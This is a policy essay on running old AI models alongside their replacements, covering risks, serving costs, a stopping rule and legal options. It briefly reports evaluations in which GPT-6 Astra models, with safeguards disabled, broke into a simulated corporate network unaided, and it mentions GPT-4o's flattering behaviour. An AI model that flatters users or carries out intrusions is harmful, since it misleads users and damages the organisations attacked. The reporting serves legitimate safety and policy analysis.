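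Many of those errors were procedural and may have been harmless, but dosing errors also fell, from 32.3% of orders to 14%. The wards moved into a new hospital at the same time, so the software may not account for the whole drop.

A compulsory shadow run before launch would impose this kind of delay on everybody. Requiring only that the old model stay available is milder, but it can still affect people who never chose that model. For example, a patient who writes to a clinic's chatbot usually can't tell which model is answering.

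A hurried switch can do more harm than a delay. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions a day. The old model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions and the new one once in 20,000. Over a 60-day notice period, staying with the old model leads to six dangerous answers instead of three. If switching without tests would cause more than three extra dangerous answers, the pharmacy should wait the 60 days. But if the old model gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions, waiting would lead to 60 dangerous answers instead of three, and the pharmacy should switch immediately or turn the assistant off.

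### Dangers that parallel running leaves untouched

Some risks come from what a new model can do, and keeping the old one running doesn't reduce them. On December 1, 2026, AISI published tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

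AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the safeguards need to block, not what an ordinary customer could do. If a criminal gets past them, keeping Sol on sale doesn't help the victim. The protections that matter here are the safeguards, limits on who can use the model, security for its weights and stronger defences at the companies that might be attacked. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

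Other developers may also reach similar abilities before a parallel period ends. In 2025, AISI found that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it warns that this doesn't predict whether models with published weights will match the most recent advances.

AI systems can also pose risks before they are released. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident centred on difficult hacking problems from a test, so a rule about customers' access to old models would not have applied.

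### When to withdraw the old system at once

The case for withdrawing an older model immediately is strong when it is causing serious harm that filters, instructions or switching to another model can't contain, and its users would be safer with the replacement or with no model at all. A claim that the new model is safer on average isn't enough, because developers say that about nearly every release.

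An attack in progress can justify withdrawing an older system even without a good replacement. If criminals are hijacking an old agent that can make payments, a few days without it will usually do less harm than leaving it on. The same applies when the developer can no longer monitor the old model or fix its safeguards, since nobody would know whether an attack was under way.

Sudden withdrawal can also be dangerous, as it was for people whose alarms stopped working when Virgin Media disconnected their phone lines. The operator should then provide a working replacement first, even a basic one. A developer can also withdraw only the dangerous use, for example by blocking a model from giving medical advice but still letting it summarise documents. In any case, the developer should keep a stored copy of the model, because researchers and courts may need to test the version people used.

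By this standard, OpenAI had a weak case for removing GPT-4o overnight in August 2025. GPT-5, its replacement, still handled many mental health conversations badly, and people who used GPT-4o for ordinary work lost it too. The case became much stronger in October, when clinicians found the updated GPT-5 clearly better and OpenAI could already move sensitive conversations to safer models. Announcing a firm end date then, with a month or two of notice, would probably have been safer than keeping GPT-4o until February.

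## What does a parallel period cost, and how long should it last?

A developer that keeps an old model running pays for it every month, while the benefit usually shrinks as customers move to the new one. The parallel period should end when another month would cost more than it is worth. Developers publish little about the cost or the benefit, but Amazon's prices for old models and studies of cloud services give a rough idea of the cost.

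### Why a little-used model is expensive

A model can answer quickly only if its weights are already in the memory of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The weights take up that space whether or not anyone sends a request. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill two 80-gigabyte GPUs. It also reports that models at Novita AI, a company that sells access to models, were idle more than 70% of the time on average.

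A little-used model also uses its GPUs inefficiently when it is working. To generate each token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory. One fetch can serve many requests at once, so a GPU costs nearly as much to run for one request as for many. Requests for the old model can't share a fetch with requests for the new one, because the two models have different weights.

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegaeon* that the least popular 94% of Alibaba Cloud's 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs. On average, a request to one of these models therefore used about 16 times as much hardware as a request to a popular model.

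The same problem shows up in the prices on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. AWS's *Claude 3 Sonnet (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists reserved capacity at $88 an hour, or $44 with a six-month commitment. Customers who share capacity pay $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, so a request that sends 1,000 tokens and receives 500 costs about one cent. A customer who made 100 such requests an hour on the $44 reserved capacity would pay 44 cents for each.

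Other costs depend more on the number of models than on the number of users. Someone has to watch each model for misuse, fix security holes in the software that runs it, update its filters when attackers get round them, and help customers. A developer can avoid some of this work by leaving the old model as it is. OpenAI calls models that no longer receive updates "legacy" models. But the software around such a model still needs fixing.

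Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. If a developer releases a model every two months and keeps each one for six months after its replacement arrives, it is always running three old models. A law requiring a year would raise that to six and about double the cost of running them. Anthropic gives no amounts, and a company that wants to retire models has some reason to stress the expense.

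Sharing GPUs more efficiently could make each extra model cheaper to run. Xiang and colleagues built a system in which several models take turns on the same GPUs, switching even in the middle of an answer. Alibaba used it to serve a group of models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192. Those models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the savings would probably be smaller for models so large that each one fills a whole server.

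### Are chips and memory still scarce?

The H100, an older Nvidia GPU, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a server with eight H100s costs about $16,000 a month. A server with eight newer B200s would cost about $56,000 a month at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour per GPU, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A popular model needs many servers, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to the cost of a full service.

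The evidence on GPU scarcity is mixed. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% on October 1. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply by late November. EconoTimes recorded rising prices for the H100, H200 and B200 that month and a fall only for the B300.

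Memory is more clearly scarce. Revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That implies an average price about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. According to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028. Team Group benefits when buyers believe this, but prices have already risen.

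The shortage could also turn into a glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk that manufacturers will end up with too much capacity. A parallel period that looks too expensive in 2026 might therefore be affordable a few years later.

### Full service, a small reserve or a stored copy

A developer can keep the old model available without running it for everyone, either by reserving a small amount of capacity for it or by storing the weights and loading them only when someone needs the model.

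| Level of readiness | Cost while nobody is using it | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | GPUs for the busiest hour, plus monitoring and support | None |
| Small reserve, running | At least one server, or about $16,000 a month with eight H100s | None for a few users, longer for everyone else |
| Small reserve, asleep | Mostly ordinary memory | A few seconds, if GPUs are free |
| Stored copy | Probably a few dollars a month | Minutes on a prepared server, possibly days otherwise |

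Full service makes sense while many customers still depend on the old model, but it is an expensive way to keep a fallback. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,000 little-used services at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. These services held about 4,000 GPUs, and about 3,000 of those belonged to services with no real traffic, which the company was keeping ready for rollbacks and later tests.

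Shi and colleagues built a system that puts an idle model to sleep by copying its weights to the server's ordinary memory, which frees the GPUs for another model. In a test with GLM-5.2, whose weights take up 373 gigabytes, a sleeping copy woke in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with just over four minutes for a full restart. The model was about as accurate after waking. It answered 95 of 100 school maths problems correctly when it slept between questions, compared with 97 and 98 in two runs without sleep.

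Users would notice some delays. When a smaller model shared its GPUs this way in a four-hour trial, answers usually began within a fifth of a second, but about 12% took more than two seconds to begin. These delays are fine for a fallback and probably tolerable for most people who still need the old model.

Sleeping copies need a lot of ordinary memory, which is now expensive, and available GPUs when they are restarted. The developer can use the new model's GPUs if that model has failed for everyone, but needs enough GPUs to run both models if it has failed only for some customers, such as those who process insurance claims.

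Storing a model is far cheaper than running it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a price of $1.95 a month to store a customised Llama 2 model and $23.50 an hour, or about $17,000 a month, to reserve capacity to run it. Anthropic describes its promise to keep the weights of all its released models as a "small and low-cost first step".

Restarting a stored model may cost more than storing it. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a forum discussion, one participant expected occasional restarts to cost nearly as much as continuous service. Another replied that running a model once a month would take very little computing, but that the cost would rise if the software it needs was hard to reinstall. The second participant seems right about computing, but a developer would also have to keep that software working. A four-minute restart is realistic only if somebody has recently checked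 that the restart works.

On Bedrock, a customer may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A business that wants the old model only as a fallback should therefore send it a request about once a week, which would also show that the connection still works.

### When to stop

The benefit and cost of one more month are:

Benefit = losses avoided by users who still depend on the old model + (chance that the new model fails that month × losses the fallback would prevent)

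Cost = serving the old model + any extra harm it does compared with the new one

The period should end when the monthly benefit falls below the monthly cost.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In the month when the new model arrives, the old one saves dependent users $2 million and is worth another $0.5 million as a fallback. Both benefits shrink by about 39% a month, as users move and the new model proves reliable. In symbols, each is multiplied by exp(−0.5t) after t months. Serving the old model and the extra harm it does cost $0.4 million a month in total. The stopping point is where:

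2.5 × exp(−0.5t) = 0.4

t = ln(2.5 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 3.7 months

A cheaper fallback changes how long full service should last. Suppose a sleeping copy works equally well as a fallback and costs $20,000 a month. Full service then costs an extra $380,000 a month and helps only the dependent users, so it should end after about 3.3 months. Because the sleeping copy costs so little, it is worth keeping for about 6.4 months.

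The rule works best when the benefit falls steadily. A tax office might hardly need its old model in February but depend on it heavily in April. The office should compare the total costs and benefits over all the remaining months, or it might switch the model off just before its busiest period.

### How a mandate can justify its own extension

A promise that the old model will stay available gives users a reason to delay migrating, but the example assumes that they migrate at the same speed whatever the law requires. Suppose instead that the benefit to dependent users shrinks by only about 18% a month, or as exp(−0.2t), and everything else stays the same.

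| Months after the new model arrives | Monthly benefit, fast migration | Monthly benefit, slow migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 million | $2.50 million |
| 2 | $0.92 million | $1.52 million |
| 4 | $0.34 million | $0.97 million |
| 6 | $0.12 million | $0.63 million |
| 8 | $0.05 million | $0.41 million |

The monthly benefit now stays above the $0.4 million cost for about eight months. A regulator who reviewed the mandate after 3.7 months would find the old model still providing about $1 million a month in benefits, two and a half times its cost. Extending the mandate would look like an easy decision, even though so many users would still depend on the old model only because the mandate had let them put off switching.

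The longer period also costs about $1.8 million more and leaves slightly more dependence on the old model when it closes. Its remaining users lose $0.39 million a month if it closes after eight months, compared with $0.32 million if everyone had hurried and it had closed after 3.7 months. Some of the extra money may still be well spent, because users who take longer might test the new model more carefully.

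To avoid this trap, a regulator could set the end date at the start, based on how fast customers could move if they believed the date would hold. It could still allow an extension for a specific obstacle, such as a missing feature in the new model, but not just because many customers haven't moved yet.

The 60% slowdown assumed in the example may be too pessimistic. When Congress postponed the 2009 television switch-off, the weekly rate at which unready homes got ready fell by only about a third. A slowdown of that size would put the stopping point at a little over five months. AI customers could react quite differently, since rewriting and testing software is much more work than plugging in a converter box.

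### Which numbers are least certain?

The length of the parallel period depends most on the speed of migration, which nobody has measured under an AI mandate. If both benefits shrank half as fast, the period would be twice as long. Doubling the monthly cost in the original example to $0.8 million would shorten it by only 1.4 months.

The value of the fallback is also very uncertain. It depends on how often a new model will fail badly and whether the old one would do better on the same requests, which is doubtful when the two make many of the same mistakes. Estimates of the extra harm could easily be wrong too. If the old model did $0.6 million more harm a month than assumed in the example, the parallel period should end after about 1.8 months. If it did $2.1 million more, there should be no parallel period.

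The price customers will pay for an old model is some evidence of how much they need it. In December 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 entered a phase on Bedrock called extended access, in which the model's provider can charge existing customers more. The price rose to $6 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received, twice the ordinary price listed in AWS's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. Customers who stayed presumably valued the old model at least that much, or couldn't move in time. But the price doesn't measure the losses of people who couldn't afford it, or of patients and clients who depend on a customer's software.

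Amazon may be giving up this source of evidence. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since September 7, 2026. It gives most of them a six-month legacy period and some only 45 days, and it doesn't mention extended access.

To apply the stopping rule, a regulator would first have to require developers to report how much they spend serving each old model and how many customers still use it.

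## How could a requirement for AI be written?

The most closely related laws do not require a developer to run an old AI model alongside its replacement. European consumer law gives companies a reason to keep an old version available, and other rules require notice or a new safety assessment. Some users have asked for much more, mostly by petitioning the companies. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to work out most of the details from scratch.

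### What existing law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services that companies supply to consumers, including subscriptions. Under Article 19, a company may change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The change must cost the consumer nothing extra, and the company must explain it clearly. If the change leaves the consumer more than slightly worse off, the company must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days.

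The consumer loses this right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. This gives the company a reason to keep the old version running but doesn't require it to, because it can let unhappy customers leave instead. The incentive is also weak for monthly subscriptions, because someone who pays $20 a month could have cancelled anyway and would get back at most the rest of one month's fee. Someone with nine months left on a $200 yearly plan could get $150 back.

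#keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) advises European subscribers to use Article 19 against OpenAI for withdrawing GPT-4o with 15 days' notice. Its template letter demands either the model's return or a refund for the period after its removal. Article 19 may support cancellation and a refund, but it doesn't oblige a company to restore the old version. OpenAI could also argue that the loss of one model among several is minor. A single member state probably couldn't require more, because the European Union intended the rules on modifying these services to be the same across the EU.

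The EU's AI Act regulates changes to high-risk systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients. After a "substantial modification", such a system needs a new compliance assessment. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The new version must pass the assessment, but the Act does not require anyone to keep the old version running.

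*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) objects that terms like this have no clear behavioral threshold. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly covers further training and misses many changes to a model's filters, instructions and routing.

The Act requires the company that sells a triage tool to monitor it throughout its life, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model, which may come from a different developer. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the new assessment takes 90, the seller would have no approved tool for 30 days, even if it started work on the day of the announcement.

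European authorities began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). PPC Land reports that full enforcement powers over models already on the market before August 2025 are due only in August 2027. GPT-4o is one of these older models. A mandate passed now could therefore extend the use of some of the models over which the Commission has the least power.

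In the United States, a triage tool may count as a medical device, in which case its maker would normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it significantly. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes planned changes and can later make them without a new application. The device must be safe and effective even if the maker never makes those changes, but the maker doesn't have to keep the earlier version available afterwards. The FDA can attach performance requirements to a plan, and someone drafting a simulcast rule for AI could borrow that approach.

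China's rules on companion-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. A provider that ends such a service entirely must give users advance notice, or prompt notice if that is impossible. Replacing the model behind a companion that stays online doesn't clearly count as ending the service, although that kind of change upset GPT-4o's users.

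The Chinese rules don't appear to require anyone to keep an old model, and they could require a provider to withdraw one. They prohibit fostering emotional dependency and require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting or suspending the service.

### Who has asked for more?

The most detailed proposal comes from GPT-4o's users. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or to sell access to it as an add-on, with a daily limit of perhaps 50,000 or 200,000 tokens. OpenAI would never update the model. A petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users*, argues that subscribers should choose which model they use. In *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, Xing Ying proposes an international fund for old models, with governments, charities and companies contributing $500 million to $1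 billion a year. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user of Google's developer forum asks Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online and reports that #Keep4o also made a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

These are appeals to particular companies or for public money, not draft laws that would bind every developer. Most also ask for indefinite access, well beyond a limited parallel period. The wider movement's demands were more varied. Of the 27,560 #keep4o posts in which Wu found a specific demand, 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained, and 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them. About 12% called for a fairer transition, with proper notice or an adequate replacement, and only 3.5% for long-term preservation or a copy that people could run themselves.

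Facchini comes closer to proposing a law. The law would require developers to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which model produced it. This would help customers know which model they are using, but it wouldn't keep a model on sale after its notice period.

An OpenAI employee known as Roon objected to keeping GPT-4o, calling it "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025 and hoping it would die soon. In a letter to 13 AI companies, a group of state Attorneys General demanded immediate action on flattering and delusional chatbot answers. The letter isn't about retiring models, but a law that forced a company to keep selling a flattering one would work against that demand.

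### Which versions and customers should it cover?

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users showed why a duty should cover individual versions and not just a model's name. But even specifying a version may not be enough. Facchini tested one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, and found a significantly different pattern of bias, though the cause is unknown.

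A requirement to keep the old version running after every change would be unworkable. If a developer adjusted a model's filters or instructions twice a month and had to keep each old version running for six months, it would be running about a dozen of them at once.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that a drafter could use to scale the duty to the size of a change. A developer would log any change to a component such as a filter, a standing instruction or a routing rule. It would update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of test prompts shifted by more than a specified amount. It would run a full new evaluation if there were a large change in what the model can do or how often it refuses requests. The drafter could require parallel running only for changes that trigger a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and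 they warn that a developer might keep the test answers steady while the model changed elsewhere.

The law also has to specify who must keep an older model running. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it as available for another 143 days. Requiring both companies to keep the same model running would be wasteful. A developer could reasonably meet the requirement through another host, as long as customers get similar prices and safeguards and don't have to rebuild their software.

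Small developers may need an exemption, because keeping a server ready costs them proportionally more. China requires a safety assessment when a companion service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and a drafter could use a similar threshold for chatbots. But a user threshold would exempt a triage tool that only 40 hospitals use, so the requirement should cover high-risk tools regardless of how many users they have.

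### Who pays, and for what kind of access?

The daily token limit that campaigners proposed would cap the cost of serving each user, but OpenAI would still have to keep at least one server ready. If that costs $16,000 a month, 1,000 subscribers could cover it by paying $16 each, but if only 50 remained, they would have to pay $320 each.

Under the European directive, a company avoids the right to cancel only if consumers can keep the old version at no extra cost, so selling access to it as an add-on wouldn't count.

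The fairest arrangement is probably for the developer to pay for the minimum period, since it chooses when to retire the model and can build the cost into its prices from the start. Customers who want longer access could pay for it. Public money is harder to justify for an ordinary migration, but it might make sense for keeping a few important models available to researchers.

A stored copy is enough for research and legal evidence. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asks whether OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights and a record of how the model behaved, and says they aren't asking for continued access.

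A fallback has to be ready quickly. A hospital that can sort messages by hand for an hour might not manage it for three days. A law that lets the developer put the old model into storage should therefore set a deadline for returning it to service, and require regular tests that the developer can meet that deadline.

### What should end the period?

A date, a usage threshold or a performance test could end the parallel period. If a law combines them, it must say whether meeting one condition is enough or all must be met. Suppose the conditions are that six months have passed and that 95% of usage has moved to the new model. If either is enough, a small clinic could lose the old model after two months because a few large customers migrated quickly. If both are required, a few reluctant customers could keep the old model running for years, a risk that the 85% test for American television also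 carried.

A performance test, like the one banks had to pass before relying on their own risk models, can at least show whether the replacement is good enough. But a new model can pass a fixed test and still be worse than the old one in some other way. Facchini asked AI models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Among the founders that DeepSeek's old model chose to fund, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With its successor, the gap was only about €9,000, so a test of that gap would have shown a big improvement. But the successor was also much less likely to fund the other founders at all, and the gap in funding rates between the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

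A better rule might start the simulcast period once a replacement was available and had passed tests chosen by someone other than the developer, and end it a fixed number of months later. The regulator could set that number by estimating when the cost of running the old system for another month would exceed the benefit. If the developer had no replacement, as with Sora 2, the rule could instead require a longer notice period, because a company should be able to leave a market.

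The developer could always keep a safe model running for longer. Only the regulator should be able to force an extension, and only for customers who face a specific obstacle, such as waiting for a medical tool's new assessment. That way, everyone else would still expect the deadline to hold.

### When should safety override it?

Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. According to Facchini, Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, and Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter but the same weights. A parallel-running law shouldn't prevent anyone from acting that quickly against a real danger. It should also let a developer add filters to an old model, even though some users would say the model they wanted had changed.

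The shutdown is also an argument for having a fallback, because anyone who had moved all their work to Fable 5 needed another model for 19 days. An older Claude model could have helped if the order didn't cover it. Some European critics worry about a wider shutdown, in which a foreign government switches off technology that hospitals and energy grids depend on. An older model from the same American company would be little protection against that. PYMNTS reports that these critics want stronger safeguards in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

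A safety exception can also become a loophole. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice includes such an exception. In October 2026 the company gave three months' notice for a version of GPT-4.1 and, according to Facchini, did not explain the shorter period. A law could let developers withdraw a dangerous model at once but require them to explain the danger to the regulator within a few days. If the regulator disagreed, the developer would have to restore the model for the rest of the notice period.

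An older AI system can run only if the developer still has a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the government restrict or shut down AI systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says it would also make companies preserve model weights and operating records after certain incidents, so that investigators could find out what happened.

### What should the developer record?

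A regulator can't enforce a simulcast requirement without knowing which model answered which requests. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the developer's published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts AI models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can later check that nothing has changed.

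The basic log should show which model the customer requested, which one answered, and when the developer changed the weights, filters or standing instructions. For a shadow run, it should also show how often the models' answers differed, who reviewed the differences and what they decided. A hospital could keep the patients' messages itself and report only the counts, so that the safety rule doesn't create a new store of private medical conversations.

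### Four options for two products

Suppose a legislator is choosing among four duties for a consumer chatbot with millions of users and for the hospital tool from the earlier example, which sorts 200 patient messages a day by urgency.

| Duty | What it requires | Consumer chatbot | Hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | The old model keeps working for a set time after the announcement | Gives people time to finish projects, but doesn't replace a companion | Gives the hospital time to test a replacement, but doesn't make it do so |
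| Guaranteed rollback | The old version can return quickly if the new one proves faulty | Helps with faults that people notice, such as flattery | Helps once staff find a dangerous error |
| Required shadow run | Both models process the same inputs before anyone relies on the new one | Can catch common regressions, but not the effects of long use | Can catch common errors before they reach patients, but takes up nurses' time |
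| Full parallel service | Every customer can use either model for a fixed period | Gives users a choice, but also keeps the old model's faults on offer | Allows a gradual move, but doesn't make anyone compare the models |

Minimum notice is the easiest duty to enforce, because the regulator mostly needs to check two dates. Ninety days' notice would have spared ChatGPT users the overnight loss of GPT-4o in August 2025. A hospital needs longer, because its shadow run would take about 112 days just to compare errors as rare as one in 1,000 messages. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications migrate, reports that Anthropic retired its Claude 3 models with 60 to 114 days' notice. Even 114 days would leave the hospital almost no time to choose a replacement or fix what the run reveals. Longer notice is feasible, since OpenAI gave a year's warning before it closed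 its Assistants API in August 2026.

A guaranteed rollback would let a hospital restore its old model the same afternoon if a nurse found, a few days after the switch, that the new one had marked a message about chest pain as routine. The guarantee should run for perhaps 30 days from the day the customer switches, so that time spent on careful testing beforehand doesn't count against it. A chatbot's developer usually switches all users at once, so one recent copy of the old version would be enough.

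A required shadow run suits the triage tool better than the chatbot, because nurses can usually tell whether a message was urgent, while chatbot users disagree about whether a warmer answer is a better one. The hospital or an independent body, not the developer, should judge the results. The law would also need to protect the right to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

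Full parallel service costs the most and adds little to a well-designed notice period, which already lets existing customers use the old model while they test the new one. Opening the old model to new customers would encourage more people to depend on it just before it closes. Full parallel service makes most sense when nobody knows who depends on the old system, as with Britain's telecare alarms.

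About 90 days' notice and a guaranteed rollback would probably be enough for the chatbot. The triage tool needs at least six months' notice, a rollback the hospital can trigger itself, and a shadow run before the hospital relies on the new model.

### Could contracts do this instead?

The strongest argument for leaving the matter to contracts is that customers differ too much for one rule to suit everyone. A hospital may value a year of stability far more than it costs to provide, while a student who asks a chatbot for recipes may not value it at all. With contracts, the hospital can buy its year without the student helping to pay for it. Legislators would also have to guess how long older models should stay available in a market that changes quickly. *When the Model Retires* cites trackers' reports that the typical lifespan of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12.

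So far, the standard contracts don't offer this protection. Facchini read the public terms of five developers and one hosting company and found none that guaranteed a stable model or notice before a particular model changed. The companies promise notice periods only in their documentation, which they can edit. Facchini could compare a promise with what happened in two cases, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4.1 and a retirement by Mistral, a French developer. Both companies gave three months' notice instead of six. Two cases are not many, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private, but only customers a developer is anxious to keep have that option.

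People who use a free chatbot have nothing to bargain with. In a survey of 645 people cited by the #Keep4o Community, 65% of users with disabilities described GPT-4o as a significant or critical accessibility aid. The respondents are unlikely to be typical, but even if only a few users rely on a model this way, they could lose something important and be unable to negotiate for it. A patient whose message goes through a triage tool has no contract with the model's developer, so the hospital in effect negotiates for them, and it may care more about the price.

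Consumer law often deals with this problem by creating rights that people can't sign away. The European Union's digital content directive makes contract terms non-binding if they reduce consumers' protection, but lets companies promise more. A law for AI could do the same by setting a minimum notice period and letting hospitals and banks pay for a longer one. It should also protect small businesses, which the directive leaves out. A two-doctor clinic has to accept the same standard terms as everyone else, and its patients may not know that it uses an AI model.
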